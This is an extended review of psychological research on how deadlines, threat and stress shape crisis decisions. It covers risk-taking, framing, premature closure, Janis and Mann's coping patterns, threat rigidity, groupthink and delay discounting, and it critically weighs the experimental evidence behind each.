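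A leader who ignored most of a briefing may still have decided well, depending on how much time there was and whether the leader picked out the right considerations. Easterbrook's account of narrowing is weakest on the second point.

Experiments support the switch to simpler rules, though its size varies. Olschewski and Rieskamp found that only slightly more people used simple rules under a tight time limit. In *The effect of time pressure on consumer choice deferral*, Dhar and Nowlis report five studies on whether consumers choose or put the choice off. Time pressure led consumers to rely more on non-compensatory rules when picking an option, and to give more weight to the features that the options did not share when deciding whether to wait. The second effect may matter more in a crisis, since waiting is often an option.

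### Does a deadline make people take risks?

Researchers have mostly studied this question by asking people to choose between a certain sum of money and a gamble, or between a safer and a riskier gamble, and the results conflict. *How Does Time Pressure Influence Risk Preferences?* (Belli, Carrillat and colleagues, 2024) is a meta-analysis of four decades of this research, covering 213 effects from 83 papers, with 65,574 participants. Time pressure increased risk-taking in 38.5 per cent of the effects and reduced it in 61.5 per cent.

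Belli's doctoral thesis, *Going to Extremes* (2018), contains an earlier and smaller version of the analysis. The average of its 94 effects was 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.22 to 0.18. About 89 per cent of the variation between results reflected real differences between studies rather than sampling error, so deadlines seem to increase risk-taking in some experiments and reduce it in others. The average in the larger collection may be different.

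Olschewski and Rieskamp suggest this could happen because time pressure makes people's choices less consistent, without changing their attitude to risk. Suppose people with plenty of time choose the riskier gamble 40 per cent of the time. Pure guessing would give 50 per cent, so more random mistakes under time pressure might raise the figure to 45, which would look like a new liking for risk. In an experiment where people with plenty of time choose the riskier gamble 60 per cent of the time, the same mistakes would lower the figure and look like a new dislike of risk.

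They tested this with 43 current and former students, who chose between the same 120 pairs of gambles twice, once with 30 seconds for each choice and once with two. Two seconds was tight, since people in a pilot test had needed a median of 1.8 seconds to tell which of two certain sums was larger. Participants chose the riskier gamble more often under the two-second limit. But when they estimated consistency and taste for risk separately, they found that consistency had fallen and taste for risk had not changed systematically. This is close to what the drift-diffusion model predicts for a lower threshold. Random error probably accounts for some of the conflict in the literature, though how much is unclear.

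### Gains, losses and a one-second limit

The wording of a choice can also change what people do, which is called the framing effect. People tend to take a certain outcome when it is described as a gain, but to gamble when the same outcome is described as a loss. If deadlines only added random error, the effect should shrink, because the share of people who gamble would move towards 50 per cent under both wordings.

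Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Time Pressure Amplifies Framing Effects in Risky Decision-Making*, found the opposite in the first of two experiments. They recruited 30 students and analysed data from 26. On a typical trial, a student received 60 imaginary yuan and chose between keeping 15 yuan for certain and a gamble with a 25 per cent chance of keeping it all and a 75 per cent chance of losing it all. The screen described the certain option as either "Keep 15 yuan" or "Lose 45 yuan". Students had unlimited time to choose in one half of the experiment and one second in the other.

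With the gain wording, the share of gambles fell from 36 per cent without a time limit to 11 per cent with one. With the loss wording, it rose from 49 to 85 per cent. Both shares moved away from 50 per cent, so random error can't explain the changes. The students probably dropped the arithmetic and followed a simple rule of taking sure gains and avoiding sure losses.

The eye-tracking data partly support this. Students made about five fixations (moments when the eye rests on one spot) per choice under the time limit, compared with about ten without it. They looked more at the gamble without a limit and slightly more at the certain option with one. Only the certain option's wording differs between the two versions.

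Some of the reported numbers are inconsistent, though. Average viewing times under the time limit add up to 1.12 seconds per choice, but each trial ended when the student answered, which took about 0.67 seconds on average and could not take more than one. With the loss wording and no time limit, students gambled 49 per cent of the time in one analysis but an average of 63 per cent in another analysis of the same experiment. Even with the higher figure, the time limit widens the gap between the two wordings from 28 percentage points to 74, so the main finding holds, but the exact sizes of the gaps are doubtful.

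Besides the deadline, the two conditions also differed in their instructions and feedback. Gong and colleagues told students without a limit to consider carefully and maximise their payoff, and showed them their points after every choice. They told the others to answer as quickly as possible, and gave them feedback only when they were too late. No money depended on the points. The instructions alone might have encouraged the students without a limit to calculate and the others to react.

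In the second experiment, which also recruited 30 students and analysed 24, one option appeared half a second before the other. This time the increase in the framing effect under time pressure was not statistically significant (p = 0.10). But the order of the options mattered under the limit with the loss wording, where students gambled 71 per cent of the time when they saw the gamble first and 53 per cent when they saw the certain loss first. Without a limit, order had a small effect in the opposite direction. If this holds for more serious choices, an adviser who has only a moment to brief a leader may influence the decision by choosing which option to mention first.

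Other experiments also produced conflicting results on framing. *Investigating the origin and consequences of endogenous default options in repeated economic choices* reports the same pattern as Gong's first experiment, with people under time pressure defaulting to the safe option for gains and the risky one for losses. But Wegier and Spaniol (2015), in *The Effect of Time Pressure on Risky Financial Decisions from Description and Decisions from Experience*, found that time pressure reduced risk-taking for losses when people read a description of the odds. *Tempus Fugit* also found that time pressure reduced risk-taking for losses, but found no change for gains. In Belli's thesis, framing explained almost none of the variation between studies.

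The effect of a deadline may depend partly on its length. *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics* describes a study in which people avoided risk when they had one second to choose but were neutral towards it when they had three or five. In one second, people may have time to read little more than "keep" or "lose", whereas with a few more seconds they can attempt a calculation but may get it wrong.

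Culture may matter too. According to Consumer Researcher's *How Does Time Pressure Influence Risk Preferences?*, a summary of the 2024 meta-analysis, time pressure produced the usual framing pattern in countries such as India, where people value economic and physical security more, and the reverse in countries such as the United States. Gong's students were in China, which might fit this pattern. The summary warrants some care because it swaps the two percentages for more and less risk-taking.

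Two results in the thesis come closer to a leader's situation. Time pressure increased risk-taking more when people did not know the exact odds than when they did, by about half a standard deviation. The increase was also larger when the outcome affected only other people than when it affected only the person choosing, but that comparison rests on four effects. Leaders in a crisis usually choose for others and rarely know the odds, so both results would be worrying if they held outside the laboratory. They may not hold for the people who reach high office. *Risk, time pressure, and selection effects* points out that people differ in how well they cope with time pressure, and that those who decide under it in real life may not resemble the volunteers in an experiment.

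## Why people and groups under threat consider fewer alternatives

A deadline can keep people from examining every alternative, and threat seems to do the same even when they have plenty of time. The main evidence is an experiment published in 1987 by the psychologist Giora Keinan, in which 101 undergraduates solved problems on a computer by choosing among several alternatives, with no time limit. Some worked under a threat of electric shocks that they could control, others under a threat they could not control, and the rest under no threat.

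The stressed students were more likely to answer before they had looked at every alternative, which psychologists call premature closure. They also tended to jump between alternatives instead of working through them in order. They had no time limit, so stress alone seems to be enough to cut a search short. They may still have had a sensible reason to hurry if answering sooner would end an unpleasant session. A leader who decides early can similarly end the strain of being undecided, even though the crisis continues.

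Whether students could control the stressor made no difference. This finding does not fit well with the theory that stress harms thinking mainly through its effects on the prefrontal cortex, because in animals a controllable stressor does not release dopamine there.

Students who searched unsystematically also got more problems wrong. This doesn't prove that the poor search caused the errors, because a confusing problem could cause both. If a problem has six alternatives and the right one is equally likely to be anywhere in the list, someone who always stops after four will miss it a third of the time. But stopping at the fourth because it is plainly right doesn't cause an error.

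### Fewer facts about each alternative

People can also shorten a search by learning less about each alternative. *Decision making under stress* (Mata, 2015) describes an experiment in which Mata, Szymon Wichary and Jörg Rieskamp showed people very unpleasant pictures immediately before each decision. The stressed participants limited their search, concentrated on the most important information and used simpler rules.

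*Probabilistic inferences under emotional stress* (Wichary and Rieskamp, 2011) reports a related experiment in which 41 psychology students had to pick the most productive of four job candidates. They opened boxes on a screen to see how each candidate scored on six traits, such as conscientiousness and creativity, some of which predicted productivity much better than others. Before each of the 56 choices, students saw a photograph for two seconds. One group saw ordinary objects and scenes, and the other saw car accidents and mutilated bodies.

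| | Stressed, first quarter | Stressed, last quarter | Unstressed, first quarter | Unstressed, last quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time spent on the least reliable trait | 5.2% | 5.8% | 11.6% | 7.4% |
| Correlation between a trait's reliability and time spent on it | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.56 |

The stressed students concentrated on the reliable traits from the start. Half of them made choices that best fitted a non-compensatory rule based on the most reliable trait, compared with 28 per cent of the unstressed students. The other unstressed students' choices were closer to a rule that weighs all six traits.

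However, stress did not reduce the total amount of search, as both groups took about the same time and opened about the same number of boxes. This differs from the later experiment as Mata describes it, so there is better evidence that stress makes people more selective than that it makes them search less.

Wichary and Rieskamp also weakened the comparison by dropping five students from the stressed group because their anxiety had not risen much. This left people who react strongly to unpleasant pictures in that group, but a mixture of strong and weak reactors in the other.

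The stressed students may not have been doing anything wrong. By the end, the unstressed students had moved most of the way to the same pattern, apparently because they had learned which traits were worth their time. Mata leaves open when a reduced search leads to good decisions. Having information about how reliable each trait was probably helped the students here, but leaders in a crisis have to work that out for themselves.

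### Janis and Mann's coping patterns

In 1977, Irving Janis and Leon Mann offered a fuller explanation of why people search poorly for alternatives. They argued that important decisions are stressful because any choice may bring losses and hurt a person's self-respect. In their account, how well people then search depends on how they answer four questions in order.

| Question | Pattern if the answer is no | What the person does |
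|---|---|---|
| Are the risks serious if I don't change course? | Unconflicted adherence | Carries on as before |
| Are the risks serious if I do change? | Unconflicted change | Takes the most obvious new course |
| Can I realistically hope for something better? | Defensive avoidance | Avoids facing the problem |
| Is there enough time to look for it? | Hypervigilance | Searches frantically and seizes on quick relief |

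Someone who answers yes to all four questions becomes vigilant, searching systematically and weighing the alternatives before choosing. Janis and Mann considered this the only good pattern for a serious decision. Vigilance requires some stress, because a person who sees no danger has no reason to search.

Suppose an ambassador hears that rebels are advancing on the capital. If she thinks they will stop at the river, she keeps the embassy open. If she thinks they will keep coming but the road to the airport is safe, she orders everyone to leave by that road. If staying and leaving both look dangerous and she sees no hope of finding another option, she is likely to avoid the problem. If she believes there is a safe way out but has only an hour to find it, she may rush between plans and then put her staff on the first convoy anyone mentions.

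The last two questions are about what the ambassador believes, and she may be mistaken. If she has a day to decide but thinks she has an hour, she will be needlessly hypervigilant.

Defensive avoidance takes several forms. George describes procrastination, in which a policymaker persuades himself that nothing needs deciding yet and so misses the chance to gather information or plan. If a deadline rules that out, he may resort to bolstering, mentally playing up one option and playing down the rest until the choice feels easy. Flattering or equally frightened subordinates make this worse by agreeing with him. He may also pass the decision to someone else.

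These patterns limit the alternatives considered in different ways. An ambassador who procrastinates never lists her options. One who bolsters has listed them but has talked herself out of all except her favourite. A hypervigilant ambassador may glance at every plan without examining any of them properly, so a historian who counted the plans discussed at her meetings might mistakenly conclude that she had searched widely.

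Some recent experimental results look more like hypervigilance than like a refusal to change. In *Complex Decision-Making Under Threat*, Laycock (2025) built a virtual world in which danger was part of the task instead of a distraction from it. People under threat took longer to improve and scored lower in the final trials than people who were not under threat, but they were also less likely to stick with one choice and responded more to short-term rewards. In a second task, where the best choice could change without warning, people under threat revised their beliefs more after each result. This helps when the situation has changed, but it leads people to abandon a good choice when a bad result was only bad luck. In both tasks people chose repeatedly and saw the results, which leaders in a crisis can seldom do.

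Mann later helped turn the theory into a questionnaire. A 1997 revision kept only four scales: vigilance, hypervigilance, buck-passing and procrastination. It no longer had a separate scale for bolstering. The questionnaire asks people how they usually decide, so it is better evidence of their everyday habits than of what they would do in a crisis.

A deeper objection is that the theory can become circular. In *Understanding the Impact of Emotional Stress on Crisis Decision Making* (2022), the American naval intelligence officer Noel Sawatzky points out that Janis and Mann derive stress from deliberation, then use stress to explain how people deliberate. A historian who finds that a cabinet searched badly for alternatives may conclude that its members were hypervigilant, then blame the bad search on hypervigilance, an explanation that no evidence could contradict.

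Sawatzky's remedy is to measure stress separately, through the cognitive complexity of leaders' thinking, and he tried this on American leaders in two early Cold War crises. Researchers usually score complexity from a person's words, by how many sides of a question the person distinguishes and how far he or she connects them. This is an improvement because a researcher can score a speech without knowing how the cabinet reached its decision. But a leader may also speak simply because he is tired, has already made up his mind, or wants an adversary to understand him. The measure is also only partly independent, because complexity is a feature of the thinking that the theory is supposed to explain. Heart rate or cortisol records would be better evidence, but archives don't contain them.

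### Whether fewer alternatives make for worse choices

Janis and Mann assumed that examining more alternatives leads to better decisions. Joan Johnston, James Driskell and Eduardo Salas tested this in 1997 by comparing two procedures on a naturalistic task, one that resembles real work. People using the "vigilant" procedure searched systematically, considered every alternative and reviewed the information before deciding. Those using the "hypervigilant" procedure performed better, although they searched selectively, considered few alternatives and didn't review the information before deciding.

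Johnston and her colleagues tested a quick, selective way of working. Janis and Mann's hypervigilance also includes fear and frantic switching, so these findings don't justify panic. They do show that a short search is not a fault in itself, and that a historian can't treat one as proof of bad judgement.

The psychologist Gary Klein gave a reason why a short search can work. Research on decisions had concentrated on the moment when someone chooses from a fixed set of alternatives. In *Decision Making in Action*, Klein, Orasanu and colleagues (1993) contend that experienced people in changing conditions often don't decide that way. In one of their examples, a fire commander at a four-storey apartment building sees through a basement window that the laundry chute is burning. He sends his crew to the first and second floors to put the fire out from above, but they report that it has already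 spread higher. He then sees smoke coming from the eaves and realises that the fire has reached the top floor. He calls for another unit and orders his crew to stop fighting the fire and search for people. They get everyone out, though the fire guts the building.

In Klein's recognition-primed decision model, an expert such as a commander first recognises the situation as a familiar type that has a usual response. He imagines carrying out that response in this particular place and goes ahead if he foresees no problem. If he does foresee one, he adjusts the plan, and if he can't fix it, he moves on to the next most typical response. He examines options one at a time and takes the first that will do, never listing and comparing them. The economist Herbert Simon had earlier called this kind of stopping rule "satisficing".

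Suppose each option has a quality between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and a person who examines several options can tell which is best. The best of n options then has an average quality of n / (n + 1).

| Options examined | Average quality of the best |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 0.89 |

For someone whose ideas are no better than random, considering a second option helps a lot, but an eighth adds very little. An expert whose first idea has an average quality of 0.80 does as well with one option as this person does with four, and decides sooner. So how much people lose by considering few options depends mostly on how good their first idea is, which depends on whether the situation resembles ones they have met before.

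Another case in the same book shows the difference that experience makes. A banker wakes with agonising pain in the left side of his face. An emergency physician suspects stress at work, a dentist replaces two bad fillings on the right side of his mouth, and another dental specialist performs a root canal. Months later a neurologist recognises trigeminal neuralgia, a nerve disorder, within five minutes, and the banker recovers. All four clinicians seem to have settled on an explanation from their own field without looking much further, but the neurologist was right because he knew this type of case.

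Recognition may feel the same to an expert whether it is right or wrong. *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students* describes an experiment in which medical students diagnosed 12 written cases, some containing a striking but misleading finding. When that finding came early in the text, students spent less time on the case and made more mistakes. They did not spend less time when it came at the end. The experiment did not involve stress, so premature closure can occur without fear or a deadline if the first clue seems to explain everything.

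Familiarity is a reliable guide only if the person had a chance to learn from the earlier cases. Fire commanders have that chance because they see many fires and soon find out whether their orders worked, but heads of government face few serious confrontations and may never learn what would have happened if they had chosen differently. Much of the evidence for Klein's model comes from interviews after the event, when people may have forgotten an option they dismissed in a second. Interviews also cannot establish whether an option the commander never thought of would have saved the building.

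A short search also makes more sense when delay is harmful and the decision is easy to reverse. The fire commander changed his orders within minutes, but no one can recall a missile after launch. A wider search is more useful when an option has to satisfy people who want different things, because experience of similar situations does not settle disagreements such as how much risk to one's own troops is acceptable to protect an ally.

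### Threat rigidity

Leaders rarely decide alone, and a group could correct for a frightened member or make matters worse. Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981) argued in *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* that individuals, groups and organisations respond to threat in similar ways. They take in less information, through fewer channels, and control passes to fewer, more senior people. Both changes push them towards the response they know best.

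A president who talks only to his closest advisers is less likely to hear from the regional specialist who knows that this crisis is unlike the last one. A smaller group also has fewer people who might propose something new. The president may then repeat the response to the last crisis partly because nobody has argued against it.

Later writers often leave out the second half of the theory. Staw and colleagues expected a group to unite behind its leader and play down disagreement when it blames an outsider for the threat and thinks it can win. If members blame their own side's failings or expect to lose, they predicted that the group would become less united, the leader's position would weaken and people would begin to dissent. A cabinet that believes it can defeat an invader should therefore be more united than one that blames its own prime minister for provoking the invasion.

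Staw and colleagues did not think rigidity was always harmful. A familiar response may be the right one if conditions have changed only a little, and it does the most damage when they have changed so much that past experience no longer applies. A later review, *Mitigating maladaptive threat rigidity responses to crisis*, reaches much the same conclusion. The success of Klein's experts also depends on whether their past experience still applies.

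The theory began as a synthesis of other people's research, and the evidence on individuals came largely from the 1940s and 1950s. Later tests have had mixed results. *Why a threat state during a task conflict may be detrimental* reports three studies comparing groups whose members felt threatened by a disagreement with groups whose members felt challenged by it. In the psychological theory behind the comparison, people feel challenged when they think they can meet the demands on them, and threatened when they think they can't. Threatened members held more rigidly to their initial views and handled information with more bias. A group whose members hold different opinions may therefore still fail to consider them.

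*Organizational Actions in Response to Threats and Opportunities* found that threats affected whole organisations as earlier writers had predicted. But Furr and Snow, in *Threat Rigidity or Threat Action*, examined the entire carburettor industry over twenty years and found a burst of innovation when a new technology threatened to replace carburettors. Those firms had years to respond, so this is weak evidence about what a government would do in three days. Laycock's results also count against rigidity in individuals, since people under threat changed their choices more readily.

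DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than four decades of this literature in *Old Habits Die Hard*. They concluded that researchers had often departed from the theory's assumptions and central arguments, and had done little to develop it. They called for clearer definitions of which threats produce rigidity, more attention to the circumstances in which it occurs, and methods that track the effects over time. The theory's popularity is therefore a poor guide to how well researchers have tested it. The theory makes separate claims about information loss, centralisation and familiar responses, so a study that supports one does not establish the whole sequence.

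### Groupthink

In 1972, Janis proposed a different explanation for poor group decisions, which he called groupthink. In groupthink, members of a close group value agreement so much that they stop testing whether their plan is sound or morally right. They come to believe that the group is invulnerable and that everyone in it agrees.

As George explains it, Janis used "groupthink" to describe how members of a group calm one another by agreeing. They face a decision that could bring disaster and disgrace, and they often have no objective way to tell whether they are right. Agreement relieves their anxiety whether or not the plan is any good, so they have less reason to keep looking for a better one. A majority sometimes silences a dissenter, but groupthink can also happen without threats because members may not want to disagree.

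George compares this to the bonds that help soldiers bear combat. Former aides to Lyndon Johnson said his senior advisers on Vietnam acted in some ways like an embattled group, protecting itself from critical views. Adlai Stevenson noticed that Johnson became very uneasy when none of his policy advisers fully approved of a decision he had made. Calvin Coolidge, by contrast, met the same need by keeping a friend, Frank Stearns, close by for company but not consulting him on policy, so that the comfort would not influence his decisions.

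Fear of other people's judgement may also discourage people from thinking hard about a problem, even before their group has formed a view. In studies that included military personnel, Laycock found that people who worried about negative evaluation were less motivated to engage with complex problems. This doesn't show that they made worse decisions.

Janis warned that the more friendly and united a group is, the greater the danger of groupthink. Staw and colleagues doubted that unity was the cause. Every case on which Janis built the theory also involved an external threat, so the threat may have started the process, with unity as one of its results. They cited an experiment in which making groups more cohesive did not do the harm to their decisions that Janis had predicted. If they are right, a friendly cabinet is in little danger of groupthink during ordinary business, and even a cabinet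 of rivals may be at risk in a crisis.

### Whether crises centralise decisions

There are several problems with treating the movement of control to the top as a general law of crises, as many writers do. Staw and colleagues themselves also predict that control loosens when a group blames itself or expects to lose. The thesis is still plausible, because the stakes are high, the matter is often secret, and a small group can meet at once.

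In 1993, Paul 't Hart, Uriel Rosenthal and Alexander Kouzmin argued that centralisation is only one of several patterns of crisis decision-making. In some crises, people close to the event act on their own authority because they can't wait for instructions. In others, the leaders at the top avoid deciding. People with formal authority may also not be in control. Cheney gave the order on 11 September 2001, but officers at the regional air defence centre did not pass it to their pilots.

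George reports, however, that organisations under stress in a crisis often search for information more widely and intensively than usual, and that rank, routine and departmental politics get in the way less. For example, a ministry that normally takes a week to clear a report may send it straight to the minister. He adds that these improvements may not occur when time is very short, and that frequent or constant crises can harm the search.

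More information does not help if it all goes to people who can't absorb it. Suppose ten agencies each send a report every five minutes, and the leader's staff need one minute to read each. They receive ten minutes of reading every five minutes and fall further behind for as long as the crisis lasts. They must ignore some reports, and centralisation makes this worse by sending everything to the same few people. This would narrow their search for alternatives even if nobody was afraid.

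### Why ready-made plans win

In a fast crisis, an organisation's existing emergency plans have an advantage over new proposals, whatever their quality, because they take less time to prepare. Suppose a government must act within six hours. The armed forces have a plan for air strikes that they can carry out after two hours of preparation. A diplomat suggests a naval blockade, which might be better, but staff would need ten hours to find the ships, draft the rules for stopping vessels and consult allies. The leaders may discuss both, but only the air strikes can be ready before the deadline, whereas with a day to respond they could choose either.

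Organisations can apply their plans mechanically even when no one is stressed or rigid. George observes that this is more likely when there is less time to adapt the plans or improvise and when crises occur more often, even though the real situation often differs in important ways from the one the planners imagined. Historians often cite the mobilisation plans of 1914 as an example.

Stress can add to the advantage of a written plan. The plan offers quick relief to a hypervigilant leader, and a leader who is bolstering can point to the expert work behind it. The people who wrote it may also be the only ones who understand it well enough to describe its faults, and they have reason to defend it. George warns that secrecy makes this worse, because outsiders are less likely to examine a department's preferred option before the leader has to approve it.

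## Whether stress shortens time horizons

A leader who picks whichever plan is ready within six hours may also give little thought to long-term consequences. George listed this short-term focus among the effects of acute stress, and it fits Ole Holsti's evidence that leaders in 1914 attended mostly to the immediate future. But "a shorter time horizon" can mean at least three things.

A president deciding whether to bomb an adversary's airfield might neglect the fact that the attack would probably break up an alliance within a year. She may foresee the break-up but care about it less than she would on a calm day. She may think only as far as the adversary's reply, so that the alliance never crosses her mind. Or she may know that somebody ought to think about the alliance but spend the whole day on calls that can't wait. A historian might not be able to tell these cases apart, because the minutes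 would contain no discussion of the alliance in any of them.

### Whether later outcomes count for less

Delay discounting means valuing a reward less the later it arrives. Psychologists usually describe it with this formula:

SV = A / (1 + kD)

A is the amount of the reward, D is the delay, and SV is the subjective value, or what the delayed reward is worth to the person now. The discount rate, k, is higher for less patient people.

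Whether a person takes 20 euros today or waits 30 days for 40 euros depends on his discount rate, k. At a k of 0.01 per day, the 40 euros are worth 40 / 1.3, or 30.8 euros now, so he waits. At a k of 0.05, they are worth 40 / 2.5, or 16 euros, so he takes the 20. The two options are worth the same at a k of about 0.033. If stress raised his k from 0.01 to 0.03, he would be much less patient but would still wait for the 40 euros.

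The formula also implies that people are most impatient when one of the rewards is available immediately. If both rewards move 60 days further away, the person with a k of 0.05 values the 20 euros at 5 and the 40 euros at 7.3, and now prefers to wait. So a leader might plan a patient policy in advance and abandon it when the crisis comes, even if stress has no effect on k.

*No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting* (Forbes, Nitschke and colleagues, 2024) combined 14 effects from 11 studies with 1,097 participants. People in these studies went through a laboratory stressor and chose between smaller, sooner sums and larger, later ones. The average difference was −0.18 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval −0.57 to 0.20), where a negative number means that stress made people discount more.

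That interval is wide. It runs from the average stressed person being more impatient than about 72 per cent of unstressed people, which would be serious in a head of government, to being more patient than about 58 per cent of them. The analysis makes a very large average effect unlikely, but it can't distinguish a moderate effect from none, so "no effects" in the title is too strong. The results also varied more than chance would explain, so even a correct average might be a poor guide to a particular situation.

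Forbes and colleagues singled out one Chinese study of 60 people because its result looked unusual on a plot. Without it, the average shrinks to −0.03 and the interval runs from −0.17 to 0.11, so any effect is probably small. This is fairly persuasive evidence, but an unusual result is a weaker reason for dropping a study than a fault in its methods.

An earlier meta-analysis by Fields and colleagues (2014) found a moderate to large link between stress and impatience across 16 studies. Only a minority of those studies put people under acute stress and compared them with an unstressed group. Others used questionnaires about how stressful people found their lives or what misfortunes they had suffered. A shortage of money may both cause someone stress and lead them to take 20 euros today because the rent is due. The link could be real for a leader worn down by months of war, but the questionnaire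 studies can't establish that stress causes impatience, and they provide little evidence about the first hours of a crisis.

Stress may shorten some people's time horizons and lengthen others'. Lempert, Porcelli and colleagues (2012), in *Individual Differences in Delay Discounting Under Acute Stress*, told about half of 113 young men that they would have to give a speech on video. Under this stress, the men who generally found life stressful discounted delayed rewards least, and those who generally didn't discounted them most. An average over both groups would therefore show little effect of stress.

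The hormones might also work against each other. Forbes and colleagues cite one experiment in which cortisol given as a drug made people prefer sooner rewards, and another that linked a noradrenaline-boosting drug to more patience. If natural stress has both effects, the result should depend on how soon after the stress people choose. But a Swiss team tested men either immediately after a stressor or 20 minutes later, and found no effect at either time.

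A newer experiment also found no clear effect, despite a strong stressor. Ríos-Flórez, Parra Restrepo and Vivares-Serna (2026), in *Urban noise-induced stress and decision-making*, played street noise at 85 to 95 decibels to 56 students in Medellín, while 78 others worked in silence. Heart rates rose by about 26 beats a minute in the noise and 4 in the silence. The students who heard the noise rated their stress afterwards at 9.7 out of 10, compared with 2.9 for the others. The two groups' discount rates did not differ significantly (p = 0.127). The comparison was not fully randomised, since 22 of the silent group came from a pilot run, but excluding them did not change the result.

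The size of the difference is more informative than the p-value. If the published figures are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical k was 0.0063 per day in the noise and 0.0057 in silence. At those rates, 40 euros due in 30 days are worth 33.7 euros now in the noise and 34.1 in silence. The difference in money is trivial, but it is in the expected direction. At about 0.28 standard deviations, the effect is also larger than Forbes's average, so this experiment doesn't rule out a small effect either. The students also answered the money questions early in the session, probably before their cortisol would have peaked.

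Stress may reduce people's willingness to sit through a delay more than their willingness to choose a later payment. Lukinova and Erlich (2026), in *Willingness to wait covaries with endogenous variation in cortisol*, studied working adults in Shanghai over several weeks without deliberately stressing them. In one task, people chose between 4 coins now and, usually, a larger number after a delay of up to 64 seconds, which they had to sit through. Those whose hair cortisol had risen tended to become less patient in this task, but not reliably so in a task with delays of days. Only 34 people had complete data, the correlation was no longer significant after correction for the number of tests, and changes in saliva cortisol correlated with patience in the opposite direction. Forbes and colleagues also mention an experiment in which acute stress did not affect how long people were prepared to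 wait, so the idea that stressed leaders can't bear to wait is still a guess.

Some evidence cited for impatience under stress doesn't test choices about delayed rewards. *Trait Anxiety Leads to “Better” Performance?* concludes that acute stress reduced people's focus on long-term rewards, but it used gambling tasks, where "long-term" means the total over many rounds rather than a later payment.

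### Whether people look fewer steps ahead

A leader can care a great deal about next year and still fail to think that far ahead. *Shorter planning depth and higher response noise during sequential decision-making* explains that thinking ahead soon becomes difficult because the possibilities multiply. If there are three possible moves at each step, there are 9 sequences after two steps, 81 after four and 729 after six. Everyone has to stop at some point, and stress or time pressure may make people stop sooner.

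In *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016) propose that people think a few steps ahead and then use past experience to judge where those steps would lead. A diplomat might think through an offer and the likely reply, then rely on her experience that talks tend to calm this adversary. With less time, she would think through fewer steps before relying on experience.

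In the test, 30 people each played about 400 rounds of a game. In each round, a player made two choices in a row and ended at one of four pictures, one of which held a reward. The reward stayed in the same place for several rounds and then moved. Each choice led to its usual destination 70 per cent of the time and to another one 30 per cent.

The informative rounds are those in which a player's first choice led to a picture it rarely leads to, and the second choice was then rewarded. A player who thinks through both steps realises that the other first choice usually leads to that picture and switches to it, while a player who thinks only one step ahead remembers that the first choice turned out well and repeats it.

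Half the players had 2 seconds for each response and half had 0.7 seconds. Those with less time showed less sign of thinking through both steps. They also showed more sign of stopping halfway, but only after rewarded rounds. This is direct evidence that time pressure makes plans shallower, though each group had only 15 people, and a deadline of less than a second is very different from one of six hours. Still, thinking through an extra step takes time under any deadline, so the result probably holds more widely, and it does not depend on fear.

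A shallow plan is sometimes as good as a deeper one, or better. In *Prospective Optimization with Limited Resources*, people collected points by touching discs that scrolled down a screen, and they seemed to balance looking further ahead against recalculating more often. When the facts change every hour, a government may do better with a short plan that it keeps revising than with a long one made on the first day.

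People may also plan for less time without planning worse. Plonski, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *How much time to figure out how to get where?*, asked people to plan and trace routes on unfamiliar maps, and analysed data from 226 participants. The message "urgent, hurry up!!!", shown with some maps, raised reported stress by about 9 points on a 100-point scale and cut planning time by 12 per cent, or about one second in nine. Routes were no longer on these maps than on those without the message. But each map had at least two routes of similar length, which limited how much hasty planning could lengthen a route.

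The evidence is more mixed for stress than for time pressure. Most of the evidence on stress comes from a game with two steps instead of three. Science News' *When stressed, the brain goes ‘cheap’* describes how Ross Otto and colleagues gave this game to 56 people, half of whom had first held a hand in icy water. *Acute Stress and Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that stress impaired strategies that need working memory but did not affect simpler ones, such as repeating whatever had just been rewarded.

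*Trait impulsivity and acute stress interact to influence choice and decision speed* calls this an established finding, based partly on earlier work by the same team, but that seems premature. In *Stress enhances model-free reinforcement learning only after negative outcome*, stress did not change the measures of planning, but it made people quicker to drop an option after a bad result. *Stress reduces both model-based and model-free neural computations during flexible learning* found that stress interfered with both planning and simpler learning. A two-step game also has no third step for people to leave out of their plans, so it can show only whether they plan at all.

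Navigation studies come closer to testing whether stress affects people's ability to imagine a future. Ekstrom (2020), in *Cognitive Neuroscience*, discusses an experiment in which stressed people relied more on familiar routes and found their way less efficiently. People have to picture a shortcut before taking it, so the result may reflect a failure to think ahead. Other navigation experiments have found different results, and *Stress affects navigation strategies in immersive virtual reality* suggests that this is likely because the stressors, their timing and the measures of performance differed.

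Navigation and imagining future events both depend partly on the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. Forbes and colleagues cite work linking a rise in cortisol after a stressor to poorer mental simulation of future events. But stress may not weaken every kind of anticipation. Zhou, Bai and colleagues (2026) report in *Stress drives the hippocampus to prioritize statistical prediction over episodic encoding* that stress shifts the hippocampus towards picking up regular patterns and away from recording individual events. If so, a stressed official might still anticipate what usually happens next but have more trouble with a crisis that departs from the pattern.

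This appears to conflict with the results on money. Picturing oneself in the future makes people more patient, so if stress makes the future harder to picture, it should also make people discount more. One explanation is that a president has to imagine the state of her alliances next year, whereas people in a money task can read the future outcome on the screen, such as "40 euros in 30 days".

### Whether urgent work crowds out distant work

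The money tasks also can't show whether urgent work leads people to neglect long-term work. In Lempert's experiment, participants saw one pair of sums at a time, had as long as they liked to choose, and could change their answer if they were unsure. They had nothing else to do, so considering the later reward didn't take time away from another task.

Because a leader's attention is limited, a crisis can crowd out less urgent work even if her discount rate, k, is unchanged and she can think ten steps ahead. If a president works for twelve hours and urgent matters normally take eight, she has four left for everything else. A crisis that adds five hours of urgent work leaves her with none. Putting the urgent matter first may be right on any one day, because the other work can wait until tomorrow, but if every day brings more urgent matters, the other work never gets done.

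In Plonski's experiment, people spent less time planning when a map carried an "urgent" message, even though they earned the same five cents for completing any map. This hints that the word itself has some effect. But people saw the maps one at a time, so they never had to neglect one to attend to another.

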